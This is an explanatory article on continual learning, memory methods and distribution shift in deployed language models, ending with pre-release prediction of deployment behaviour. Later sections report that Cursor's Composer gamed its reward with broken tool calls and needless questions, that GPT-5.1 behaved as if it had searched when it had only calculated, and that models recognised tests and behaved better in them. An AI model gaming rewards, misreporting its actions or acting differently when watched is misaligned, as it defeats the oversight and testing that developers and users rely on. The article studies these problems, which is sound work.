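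Fine-tuning did better on the other datasets, but context still worked better. The gap was smaller for the invented comparisons and large for the deductions. On the articles about gruds and abmes, fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles indirectly supported the answer. Questions about a category were hard with either method when the articles stated only which larger category it belonged to.

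The researchers then used the model's skill with context to improve the fine-tuning data.

1. The model rewrites each sentence on its own, producing rephrasings and reversals.
2. With the whole dataset in its context, it takes one document at a time and writes out what follows from combining it with the rest.
3. The researchers add all of this text to the original documents and fine-tune on the larger set.

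Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as context on the celebrities, and better in many of the other tests. Everything in the added text follows from the originals, but it states outright what the model would otherwise have to infer. Wexcombe could combine "part 42 is the pump seal" with "vinegar damages the pump seal" to generate "never clean part 42 with vinegar", and train on that too. It would have to check the generated sentences, because training would also teach the model any false ones.

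The study mainly used one model, from 2024, so the size of the gap may differ today. Lampinen and colleagues expect context to keep its advantage, because other researchers have seen reversals fail after fine-tuning and succeed in context in several models. They also suspect that nonsense words make it harder for a model to use what it reads in context, so the advantage of context would be larger for ordinary material.

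### What it costs to change the weights

Fine-tuning a model on text about coffee machines could make it worse at Portuguese, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. Other methods penalise large changes to the model's original predictions, or train only a small part of the weights.

Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that forgetting is a smaller problem than its reputation suggests. Much of the older research used small networks, and larger, pretrained networks forget less. Knowledge that seems lost often survives in the earlier layers, and retraining the last layers recovers it. Language models also go through pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in turn, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Lampinen makes a similar case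 about loss of plasticity, in which early training leaves a network less able to learn later tasks. Lampinen's main worry is that earlier tasks don't help enough with new ones. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models benefit less from their experience than one might hope.

The point about training stages is good evidence that developers can control forgetting. But Wexcombe doesn't have the old data to replay or the means to test the result widely, as developers do.

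Forgetting is also easy to miss. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures how well an updated model predicts new text, and also tests knowledge, reasoning, common sense and other languages, because a change in prediction doesn't necessarily mean a change in ability. *Thomson* (2026), which adapts existing models for institutions that want control over their own AI, calls for broad tests that show what has changed since the starting version. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the score on skill $i$ after update $t$ in a table $R_{t,i}$. If Wexcombe's assistant scores 90 on returns just after learning the policy and 70 after a later update about repairs, the table shows a 20-point loss that a single test after the last update would miss.

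Updates to the weights are slow, too. When Wexcombe cut its returns period in March, it could change one line of the policy in the context. If the old period had been in the weights, the firm would have needed new training data, a training run and another round of tests, and the model might still have occasionally given the old answer of 30 days.

### What it costs to keep everything in the context

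If new knowledge goes into the context, the model has to process it for every conversation. If the new manual takes 100,000 tokens and 2,000 customers write in a day, the assistant processes 200 million tokens of manual that day. Providers lower the price by storing and reusing the intermediate results of processing a text, known as the KV cache. But the cache takes up memory on expensive chips and grows with the length of the text. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it cost too much to run.

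Paying to put more in the context doesn't ensure that the model will use it all. In CL-bench, the test of unfamiliar rules, more than half of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the context. Epoch AI describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business and sometimes behave erratically and lose large sums well before the context window is full. It also reports that models can keep returning to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so users prefer to start a new one. Even Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets in context, because the documents interfered with one another as the context grew.

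Facts that change often or concern only one customer belong in the context. Training the weights makes the most sense for a large body of stable knowledge that the model needs all the time.

### Retrieval, notes, compaction and test-time training

Developers have several ways to work around the limits of the context window. One is retrieval, which puts only the relevant part of a large collection into the window. It usually works like this.

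1. A program cuts the documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a customer writes, the program converts the message in the same way.
3. It finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the message's and inserts the best few into the context.
4. The model answers from those passages.

The collection can be enormous, but the model receives only the passages that the search returns. If Wexcombe's policy gives the 14-day limit on one page and the exception for faulty pumps on another, the search may return only the limit, and the assistant will refuse a refund that is due.

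A model can write notes after one task for the harness to insert in later ones, and these notes can hold lessons that no document contains. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with agents whose weights stayed fixed, giving them 97 tasks four times each. After a failed first attempt, the system stored a verified rule that the agent could retrieve on later attempts. With Mistral Large, the versions with and without a memory solved between 5 and 9 tasks on the first attempt, when the memory was empty. Chance can explain that difference. Both versions with a memory then improved. Because the later attempts repeated the same tasks, this is good evidence that notes stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but much weaker evidence that they help with new tasks.

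Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with the model's own summary, so the model has to predict which details will matter later. If each summary kept 95 per cent of these details, ten rounds would leave about 60 per cent. Some researchers compress the KV cache instead, which may preserve knowledge that is hard to put into words.

Test-time training changes the weights while the model is in use.

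1. The system takes a stretch of the context, such as a chapter of the manual.
2. The model predicts each token of it, as in pretraining.
3. The system takes a small step that makes the real tokens more likely, often adjusting only some of the weights:

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_t\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

4. The model uses the new weights $\theta'$ for the next chapter and for the customer's question.

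Here $\eta$ is the step size. What the model learns lasts only if the provider keeps $\theta'$. *Nested Learning* (2025) classes test-time training as a kind of in-context learning, because what the model learns does not persist once the context is gone. A provider that kept $\theta'$ would again face the problem of forgetting, and would need separate weights for every firm that wanted to keep its lessons private.

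*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) criticises the usual evidence for such methods. Researchers often show that a model predicts nearby text better after the update, but this doesn't establish that it will remember next week that a customer wants calls only after six. The paper recommends testing what the model does and comparing it with a system that keeps the same information as text. This seems fair, because a text note is easy to make and anyone can read, correct or delete it.

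Developers can also combine these methods. In context distillation, they train a model to respond without a document as it would with the document in its context, which moves the knowledge into the weights. Lampinen's essay suggests that a system might write notes, retrieve them when it needs them and later distil them into the model. He doesn't know whether that would be enough, because context windows are limited and developers can't distil every conversation.

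### Work that lasts for months

An employee learns a job over months or years. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads about 30,000 tokens of text a day, or about three research papers. Over 500 working days, about two years, that is 15 million tokens, 15 times what the largest Claude context windows hold. Records of the employee's thinking or screen would be longer. The table uses Epoch AI's assumptions for both, with an eight-hour day for the screen recordings.

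| What the record contains | Tokens a day | Tokens in 500 days |
|---|---|---|
| Text the person reads | 30,000 | 15 million |
| Text plus the person's thoughts in words | about 100,000 | about 50 million |
| The screen, at two images a second | 14.4 million | 7.2 billion |

A model that reread the full text history every morning, without a cache, would process about 3.8 billion tokens over the 500 days, far more than if it read the history once.

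Dario Amodei thinks current methods may nevertheless suffice. In his interview with Patel, he described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-term. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Together with the broad knowledge from training, he said, this may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't certain. In programming, for example, a new engineer may need six months to understand a firm's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context. He said unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints about Claude Code. He regards lengthening the context window as an engineering problem, which involves training on long contexts and finding the memory to serve them. He also saw a good chance that a single model would learn on the job within a year or two, but thought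 most of the economic value didn't depend on it.

Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code serves as a memory, and few other jobs have anything like it. He said his video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" at picking clips from a transcript, he said, but he can't help them improve as he would an employee. In a December 2025 essay, he predicted that developers would release something called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people at it could take another 5 to 10 years. He expects gradual progress, as with in-context learning after GPT-3. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck.

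Nathan Lambert also replied to Patel, in his newsletter Interconnects. A reader there suggested that the two are partly talking about different things. Patel means lasting changes to the weights, while the "memory" that Lambert discusses is closer to in-context learning. If so, both could be right about the mechanism they have in mind, though customers would care only whether the assistant improves.

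Window length is probably not the obstacle to Patel's clip-picker. If he wrote 1,000 tokens of comments on clips every day, he would have half a million tokens after 500 days, which already fits in a large window. If a model with all those comments in its context still chose clips badly, a longer window wouldn't help, because the model would be failing to work out his taste from the examples. CL-bench found that models were worse at working out rules from data than at applying stated ones, which partly supports Patel. For jobs that people learn by watching a screen all day, length remains a serious obstacle too. Epoch AI reported that windows were growing 30-fold a year, but the largest Claude windows are no longer than the million tokens it gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

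### Does experience improve the next task?

Continual Learning Bench (2026), which Snorkel AI developed with university researchers, tests this directly. A system works through a sequence of problems that share some hidden structure, and learning that structure could help it do better on later ones. The structure is specific to the test, so knowledge from training shouldn't reveal it.

| Sequence | Problems | What the system could learn |
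|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 19 | How two code libraries are organised |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Studying a fictional disease | 20 | What determines survival across five studies |
| Querying a database | 40 | Odd table names and units |
| Playing poker | 120 | The habits of three kinds of opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How products sell in each city |

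In the database sequence, for example, a system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer after $q$ queries scores $1-q/15$, and a wrong answer scores 0. A system that has learned that electronics prices are in cents needs fewer queries. After question 20 the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes false.

A high score could simply mean a capable model. To isolate learning, the researchers run each system twice, once carrying its experience forward ($r^{\text{sf}}$, for "stateful") and once with a reset before every problem ($r^{\text{sl}}$, for "stateless"). The gain is the difference, and they divide it by the room the system had for improvement:

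$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r^{\text{sf}}-\bar r^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{sl}}}$$

If the maximum score is 1, a system that averages 0.40 when reset and 0.55 when it keeps its experience has a gain of 25 per cent, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The reward score uses the same scale for every system, with zero set at GPT-5.4's score with resets and a plain history, and 100 per cent at the maximum.

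The simplest system keeps the whole history in the context. In "Notepad", the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, while ACE keeps a playbook that it revises after every problem. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, compact their history as it grows. The table gives scores from Snorkel AI's revised leaderboard for the two models tested with the most methods.

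| Model and method | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, plain history | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Notepad | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain history | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
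| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Notepad | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |

Plain history earned the highest reward with both models, and the researchers conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems. The gains are less clear-cut. On GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained more than plain history but earned less reward, because the gain compares a system with itself and Mem0 evidently did worse than plain GPT-5.4 when both started afresh. The scores are also noisy. In the original paper, plain history and Mem0 had almost identical gains on GPT-5.4, with margins of error of 9 and 6 points, and Notepad's gain on that model was half its current value.

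Even the best systems achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. In the original results for Sonnet 4.6 with plain history, learning was clearest in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, and slight in poker, software and the disease studies. No system worked out the structure behind the disease, although experts had judged it learnable. Models often kept early, wrong conclusions despite feedback, and notes could preserve information that had gone out of date. For example, a Wexcombe assistant with "returns within 30 days" in its notes could keep repeating this after March.

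The researchers also separately measured how well systems carried lessons into a new phase of a sequence and how fast they improved within a phase. Sonnet 4.6 with Notepad carried lessons over best but adapted more slowly. GPT-5.4 with plain history improved within phases but kept almost nothing useful when conditions changed. Notes may therefore help an assistant that moves between different kinds of work, even if they lower its average reward.

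These sequences have at most 120 problems, so the plain history usually fits in the context window. A history of 15 million tokens wouldn't fit, and the model would need some form of memory. The researchers haven't yet tested methods that update the weights or published human scores, and the leaderboard has no model of GPT-6 Astra's generation. Astra's jump in score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context management also suggests that a memory system designed for a particular model can help a great deal. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), from other researchers, makes the same kind of comparison. It has agents write reusable skills as they work through five streams of 100 tasks, and compares the results with separate attempts at each task.

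### Products that retrain on live use

Cursor already updates two of its models from what its users do. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. Cursor reports that a model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1.01), so the improvement was that they had fewer bad ones to ignore.

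The improvements to Composer, the coding agent that Cursor updates about every five hours, are smaller. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 per cent and delays fell by 10.3 per cent, according to Cursor's figures as reported by Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site. Composer also learned to game the reward, according to a summary on daily.dev, by producing broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

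Cursor pools signals from many users to improve one model for all of them, which isn't the kind of learning Patel wants for his video editors. If Wexcombe's programmers have an odd convention for naming files, their clicks will hardly affect the shared weights, so Composer will still have to get the convention from its context.

### Safety tests of a model that keeps changing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how safety tests could stop being valid once a model learns in use, a concern Yejin Choi also raises.

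The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. Giving in usually pleases users, so a model that learns from user satisfaction may refuse less and less over thousands of conversations, even if nobody attacks it. It might also learn from legitimate users how to exploit software. The weights that make a model refuse are not separate from those that hold its other skills, so ordinary forgetting could also erode its safety training.

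Continuous testing is not enough, because a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. The article proposes limits on how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, logs of what it learned, and a separation between parts that learn and parts that stay fixed. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, though it says researchers don't yet have the tools to do this. None of these proposals is fully developed.

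Cursor's practice falls between frozen models and constant learning. It releases distinct versions, and each must pass quality checks first, according to the news item *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*. But an outside institute could hardly finish a thorough safety evaluation in five hours, so it would have to rely on tests of earlier versions. According to the Oxford article, continual learning in the most advanced models is some way off. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume.

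Keeping the weights fixed avoids only part of the problem. An assistant with six months of notes can behave quite differently from the one its developer tested with an empty memory, and a note such as "customers who complain twice usually deserve a refund" could weaken a rule much as a change to the weights would. The advantage of the note is that Wexcombe can find and delete it, but only if someone reviews the notes. The firm should therefore test its assistant with the notes loaded, and repeat the tests as the notes grow.

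## How far does real use depart from the training data?

The usual way to measure distribution shift is to compare a sample of the prompts a model was trained on with a sample of the prompts users sent later. Wexcombe could compare a few thousand of the customer messages it used for fine-tuning last winter with a few thousand from this month. This is narrower than tracing a model's outputs to its pretraining text, and it doesn't require answers or grading. But Tamang and colleagues point out that researchers haven't settled on the best way to detect shift in complex data, and the common measures can give different results.

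### Comparing two samples of prompts

The simplest measure is word overlap. BLEU, a score devised for machine translation, measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in one sample also occur in the other. It detects new product names, new stock phrases and a change of language, but it doesn't measure meaning. "Where's my parcel?" and "Has the order shipped yet?" have no words in common but need the same reply. "Can I return it after 10 days?" and "Can I return it after 20 days?" share nearly every word, but Wexcombe's 14-day limit gives them opposite answers.

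Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a sample of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If a model fine-tuned on last winter's messages has a higher perplexity on this month's, the wording or subjects of the new messages are probably less familiar to it.

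Perplexity can't detect a loss of variety, because it scores each text separately and takes an average. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced more and more of a sample of generated text with copies of a single text, and the sample's perplexity fell, which is supposed to mean better text. Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. With GPT-2 Large as the reference, text from GPT-2 Large itself scored 7.5 and text from the more powerful GPT-2 XL scored 8.5.

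MAUVE compares the samples as wholes. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works on any two collections.

1. A language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
2. A clustering program sorts the prompts from both samples together into groups with similar embeddings.
3. The program counts what share of each sample falls into each group. Call these shares $P_k$ and $Q_k$.
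4. It compares both sets of shares with a series of mixtures, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, and combines the results into one score between 0 and 1. A higher score means more similar samples.

The comparison in the last step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{R_k}$$

Suppose half of Wexcombe's December messages are about limescale and half about parcels, while in January half are about parcels and half about unwanted presents. Each month then has a divergence of 0.35 from an equal mixture of the two. The divergence would be 0 if the months had the same mix of subjects and 0.69 if they had no subject in common.

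MAUVE therefore detects both new kinds of request and the disappearance of old ones, even if the wording of each request is ordinary. It misses changes within a group, and *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that the embedding is crucial to its success. A common choice is the model's internal state at the last token, but Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score then misses random changes near the start of a text. Averaging the states at all positions solves that problem but makes the score too sensitive. When they inserted a meaningless marker token into 10 per cent of positions, the score was already close to zero, so it couldn't fall much further as the damage got worse.

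The guide to the MAUVE software, *MAUVE*, recommends using the score only for relative comparisons, with identical settings and at least a few thousand texts in each sample. Smaller samples tend to score too high. Kornhardt and colleagues propose a replacement, SOL, which keeps the states at every position instead of one summary per text and compares the samples with a form of Wasserstein distance. SOL detected the changes at the start that MAUVE had missed and agreed better with human rankings. But they developed it to evaluate generated text, so its value for users' prompts is untested.

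All of these measures use only the prompts, so they can't detect concept shift, in which the right answer to the same question changes, as happened when Wexcombe shortened its returns period.

### How many requests are of a new type?

A firm may want a simpler number, the share of tomorrow's requests that will be of a type it has never seen. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, a 2024 paper, puts the question in terms of coloured balls in an urn. After drawing some balls, what is the chance that the next one has a new colour? *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls this chance the missing mass. If $S$ is the set of all types and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the types of the requests in the sample, it is

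$$M=Q\big(S\setminus\{s_1,\dots,s_n\}\big)$$

This seems impossible to know, since it concerns exactly what the sample left out. The Good-Turing estimate gets it from the number of types that occur exactly once, $N_1$:

$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 requests, of which 30,000 are the only one of their type. If we remove one request at random and treat the other 999,999 as the sample, the chance that the removed request is of a type not in the sample is 30,000 in 1,000,000, or 3 per cent. So about 3 per cent of new requests will be of a new type.

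The estimate is accurate if the requests are independent draws from an unchanging mix. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's expected squared error is at most about $0.617/n$ for $n$ requests. For a million requests, the typical error is less than 0.1 percentage points. For 2,000 messages, one busy day at Wexcombe, it could be as much as 1.8 points.

Real logs break both assumptions. If an impatient customer sends the same odd question twice, its type no longer counts as seen once, although only one person has asked it. The mix of messages also changes. If Wexcombe starts selling to cafés, and they send 5 per cent of next month's messages, all of new types, the real share of new types will be nearly 8 per cent (0.95 × 3 + 5), which no one could have predicted from the old log.

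The answer also depends on what counts as a type. LMArena's *How Many User Prompts are New?* analysed 355,575 comparisons from a site where people send a prompt to two models and choose the better answer. It counted a prompt as fresh if its similarity to every earlier prompt was below 0.7. About 75 per cent of each day's prompts were fresh, and many of the repeats were greetings, standard test questions and prompts that people had submitted several times. With types as broad as "a question about a delivery", Wexcombe might go months without seeing a new one. A firm should therefore define types by what the assistant has to do differently, so that a new type is one that may need new instructions.

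### WildChat and the LENS study

Researchers need dated prompts from identifiable groups of users to measure shift in real use, and companies rarely publish any. The main public source is *WildChat*, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website to users who agreed to the release of their conversations. They collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. About 22 per cent came from the United States, 16 per cent from Russia and 10 per cent from China. In a sample of English conversations, 62 per cent of first prompts asked for creative writing or help with writing, and under 7 per cent were about programming.

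Zhao and colleagues also tested coverage by fine-tuning a small Llama model on the prompts from one dataset at a time and measuring how well it predicted the prompts in the others. For two of the other datasets, the model trained on WildChat predicted the prompts better than every model except the one trained on that dataset. WildChat evidently covers much of what other public collections contain, but their prompts came from similar kinds of users.

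Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat to examine what shift does to a model. Their framework, LENS, reproduces the position of a company that fine-tunes a model on the prompts it has and then receives different ones. They kept 479,000 distinct English first prompts and divided them in three ways:

- by time, into twelve equal periods that they call months
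- by user group, according to when people first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent
- by place, into nine cities and regions, including Moscow, Paris, Tokyo and California

Seegmiller and Preum paired different parts of the data to create 192 settings. In each, they trained a model on one part and tested it on prompts from another. In a time setting, for example, the model might train on months 0 to 2 and answer prompts from month 5. For comparison, they trained an "oracle", a copy of the same starting model, on data that matched the test prompts but didn't include them. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to each of 100 test prompts and chose the better one or rated them a tie.

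They fine-tuned three starting models of 7 to 14 billion weights on each of 27 training sets, giving 81 models, not counting the oracles. They also measured the shift between each training set and its test prompts. The last row of the table gives the same measurements for pairs of random samples from WildChat, which should show no shift.

| | MAUVE | BLEU | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
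|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

The paper also gives the loss rate for user groups as 88 per cent. By both measures, prompts differ clearly between periods, groups and places. Perplexity showed much smaller differences, and on average was no higher between user groups than between random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models could already predict the prompts well because they had been pretrained on vast amounts of text.

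Researchers read 90 pairs of prompts to find out what had changed. Each pair combined a typical training prompt with an untypical later one. The later prompts tended to be longer and to give detailed instructions about format. In one pair, the earlier prompt asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", and the later one gave the model rules for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Heavy users often sent the same template many times with small changes. Choosing prompts this way exaggerates the contrasts, so the pairs suggest causes but don't show how common those causes are.

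### What the loss rates mean

Seegmiller and Preum report a "73% average loss", meaning that the mismatched model lost 73 per cent of its comparisons with the oracle on average, not that its accuracy fell by 73 per cent. If the oracle's answers were always slightly better, the mismatched model would lose every comparison, though users might hardly notice the difference.

The model with older data lost 44 per cent of comparisons, only slightly more than the roughly 41 per cent that two equally good models would each lose if they tied as often. It won about 46 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Even this small disadvantage may come from the answers in WildChat rather than the prompts. The models learned from both, and from January 2024 more of the answers came from GPT-4 than from the weaker GPT-3.5, so an oracle with later data may have had better answers to imitate.

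That explanation doesn't work for user groups and places. Every group's data trains the oracle in some settings and the mismatched model in others, so a model trained on a group with better answers should often win even when it is mismatched. Mismatched models almost never won. This is evidence that matching the users matters, but the results are too one-sided for that alone to explain them. Both models start from the same weights and differ only in a short round of fine-tuning, on 10,000 examples for user groups and 5,000 for places. It is hard to see why that difference would make one better on nearly every prompt, including ordinary requests for a story or an article.

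Near-copies are one possible cause. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts, but a heavy user's template with one word changed counts as a different prompt. The oracle could therefore have been trained on many versions of a test prompt when the other model had been trained on none. This would help a firm with regular customers, but less than the ability to follow a whole group's instructions would. Near-copies seem less likely to explain the results for users who sent few prompts. One could check this by training two models on separate random samples and having the judge compare them. Seegmiller and Preum report such a baseline for the shift scores but not for the loss rates.

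The table also raises doubts about MAUVE as a warning of harm, since user groups differed less than time periods by this measure but had twice the loss rate. But the two loss rates aren't strictly comparable. An oracle for month 7 trains on months 0 to 7, so half of its data comes from the same months as the data for a model trained on months 0 to 3, and only an eighth comes from month 7. An oracle for a user group trains entirely on that group. If the oracle for each time period had also trained only on that period, the loss over time might have been much higher.

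MAUVE was more informative within each type of shift. As the time between training and use grew, so did both the measured shift and the losses. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places, with a score of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77 per cent of comparisons on California's, below the average of 88 per cent. MAUVE may therefore help a firm compare this month's shift with last month's, even if it can't show whether a new region matters more than a new year.

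The extremely low score for place should also be read with caution. LENS averages the model's internal states over each prompt, and Kornhardt and colleagues found that scores computed this way drop close to zero after fairly minor changes. One of the representative prompts from Paris is in French, although the data was supposed to be English only. A modest number of non-English prompts or local names might lower the score a lot. LENS also used samples of 1,000, which is smaller than the MAUVE guide recommends, though this affects the random baseline too.

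The starting models are far smaller than those that leading developers offer, and frontier models have already learned from a much wider range of prompts. The 14-billion-weight model was no more robust than the smaller ones, but this is little evidence about models a hundred times the size. The judge is also a language model and may prefer answers in a familiar style. The order of the two answers may also have affected its choices, even though it was told to ignore it. So the study is good evidence that prompts vary with time, place and user, but weaker evidence about how much this harms a current assistant.

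### Do users change, or do new users arrive?

WildChat's users are unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot for the general public. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 22 per cent of conversations in WildChat and 3.5 per cent in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5 per cent in WildChat and 5 per cent in Copilot. Overall, WildChat's conversations most resembled those of Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat also contains many prompts that appear to be automated, with one template repeated for thousands of texts. Most of these arrived after the period that LENS covers, but the LENS results still describe an expert minority better than the average customer of a coffee-machine firm. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring public chat logs, shows a cluster of Midjourney prompts in WildChat and a cluster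 of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection.

Hicke and Tomlinson then followed about 12,000 Copilot users from April to September 2024. The mix of requests changed quickly in those six months.

| Purpose of the conversation | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| More complex research | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
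| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Use of the chatbot changed mainly because newcomers had different habits from earlier users, not because people were learning to use it for harder things. Individual users hardly changed, though over time they tried 10 to 30 per cent fewer kinds of task. Those who became heavy users had behaved like heavy users from their first conversations. A language model assigned the categories, and its agreement with people on similar labels is only moderate to high, so the exact shares are uncertain.

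If this holds generally, much of the apparent shift over time comes from changes in who is asking. Wexcombe should then worry less about its regular customers changing than about gaining new kinds of customers, for example by selling to cafés or opening a shop in Portugal. This also fits the larger losses that LENS found between groups, though those have other possible causes.

OpenAI's own study reached a different conclusion about one trend. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 per cent of the total to more than 70 per cent in about a year. They attribute this mainly to changes within each cohort of people who joined at about the same time, rather than to the arrival of new kinds of users. Both studies may be right, since they cover different products and measure different things. A cohort's overall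 use can also change without any member changing their habits. If people who came for work leave sooner than people who came for advice about their lives, a shrinking share of the cohort's messages will be about work.

Anthropic studies real use through a system called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations and groups the summaries so that analysts can examine patterns without reading private chats. Its Economic Index tracks which work tasks people bring to Claude. According to Hicke and Tomlinson, research connected with the Index's March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, compares users by how long ago they signed up. This comparison alone can't show whether people improve with practice, because early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, as Copilot's heavy users were, and people who got poor results may have stopped using the product. Researchers would have to follow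 the same individuals over time to separate these possibilities.

These company studies describe how the deployment distribution changes, but they don't compare it with the training distribution. OpenAI and Anthropic have their training data and their users' conversations, so they could measure the distance between them and repeat LENS on frontier models. Before a release, they can also replay recent traffic through the new model. A firm like Wexcombe has only its own logs, but those contain the conversations that matter most to it. It could compare each month's messages with its fine-tuning data, using the difference between two random halves of the same month as a baseline, and make the comparison separately for new and returning customers. Someone would still need to read a sample of the replies to catch answers that have gone out of date.

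## Can developers predict behaviour in use before release?

Comparing old prompts with new ones shows how requests are changing, but not how the next model will respond to them. If the developer of Wexcombe's assistant is about to replace the model, Wexcombe would like to know before release how often the new one will promise refunds that the policy forbids.

### Why prepared tests predict real use poorly

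Developers usually test a new model on prompts written by people, generated by another model, or taken from past conversations that went badly. These tests can show that a model is capable of a certain failure, but they are poor evidence of how often it will fail in ordinary use.

Behaviour in use is hard to predict partly because developers write tests only for failures they have thought of. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and was not tracking it at the time.

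The test prompts are also unrepresentative. OpenAI tests each model on hard prompts taken from conversations where earlier models gave poor replies, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The tests can even be wrong about whether a new model will be safer or less safe in use than the one it replaces. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of replies that were unsafe rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent on the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing, but the rate of such replies in ChatGPT fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

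Testing a new model on prompts that an old model failed can also make the new one look better than it is. Suppose two models each fail on one prompt in a hundred, but on different prompts. A test made up of the first model's failures would show a failure rate of 100 per cent for the first model and zero for the second, though both would serve users equally well.

Models can also recognise a test and behave better in it, as o3 may have done after its anti-scheming training. OpenAI writes in a post that this evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model's conduct matches what its developers want. According to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research found no egregious misconduct in its preliminary tests of the model, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo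 doubted the tests could provide much evidence.

### How Deployment Simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed to avoid these problems. It replays real conversations using the new model.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest, including the old reply.
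2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer fixes the instructions for a grading model, which counts how often each kind of failure occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

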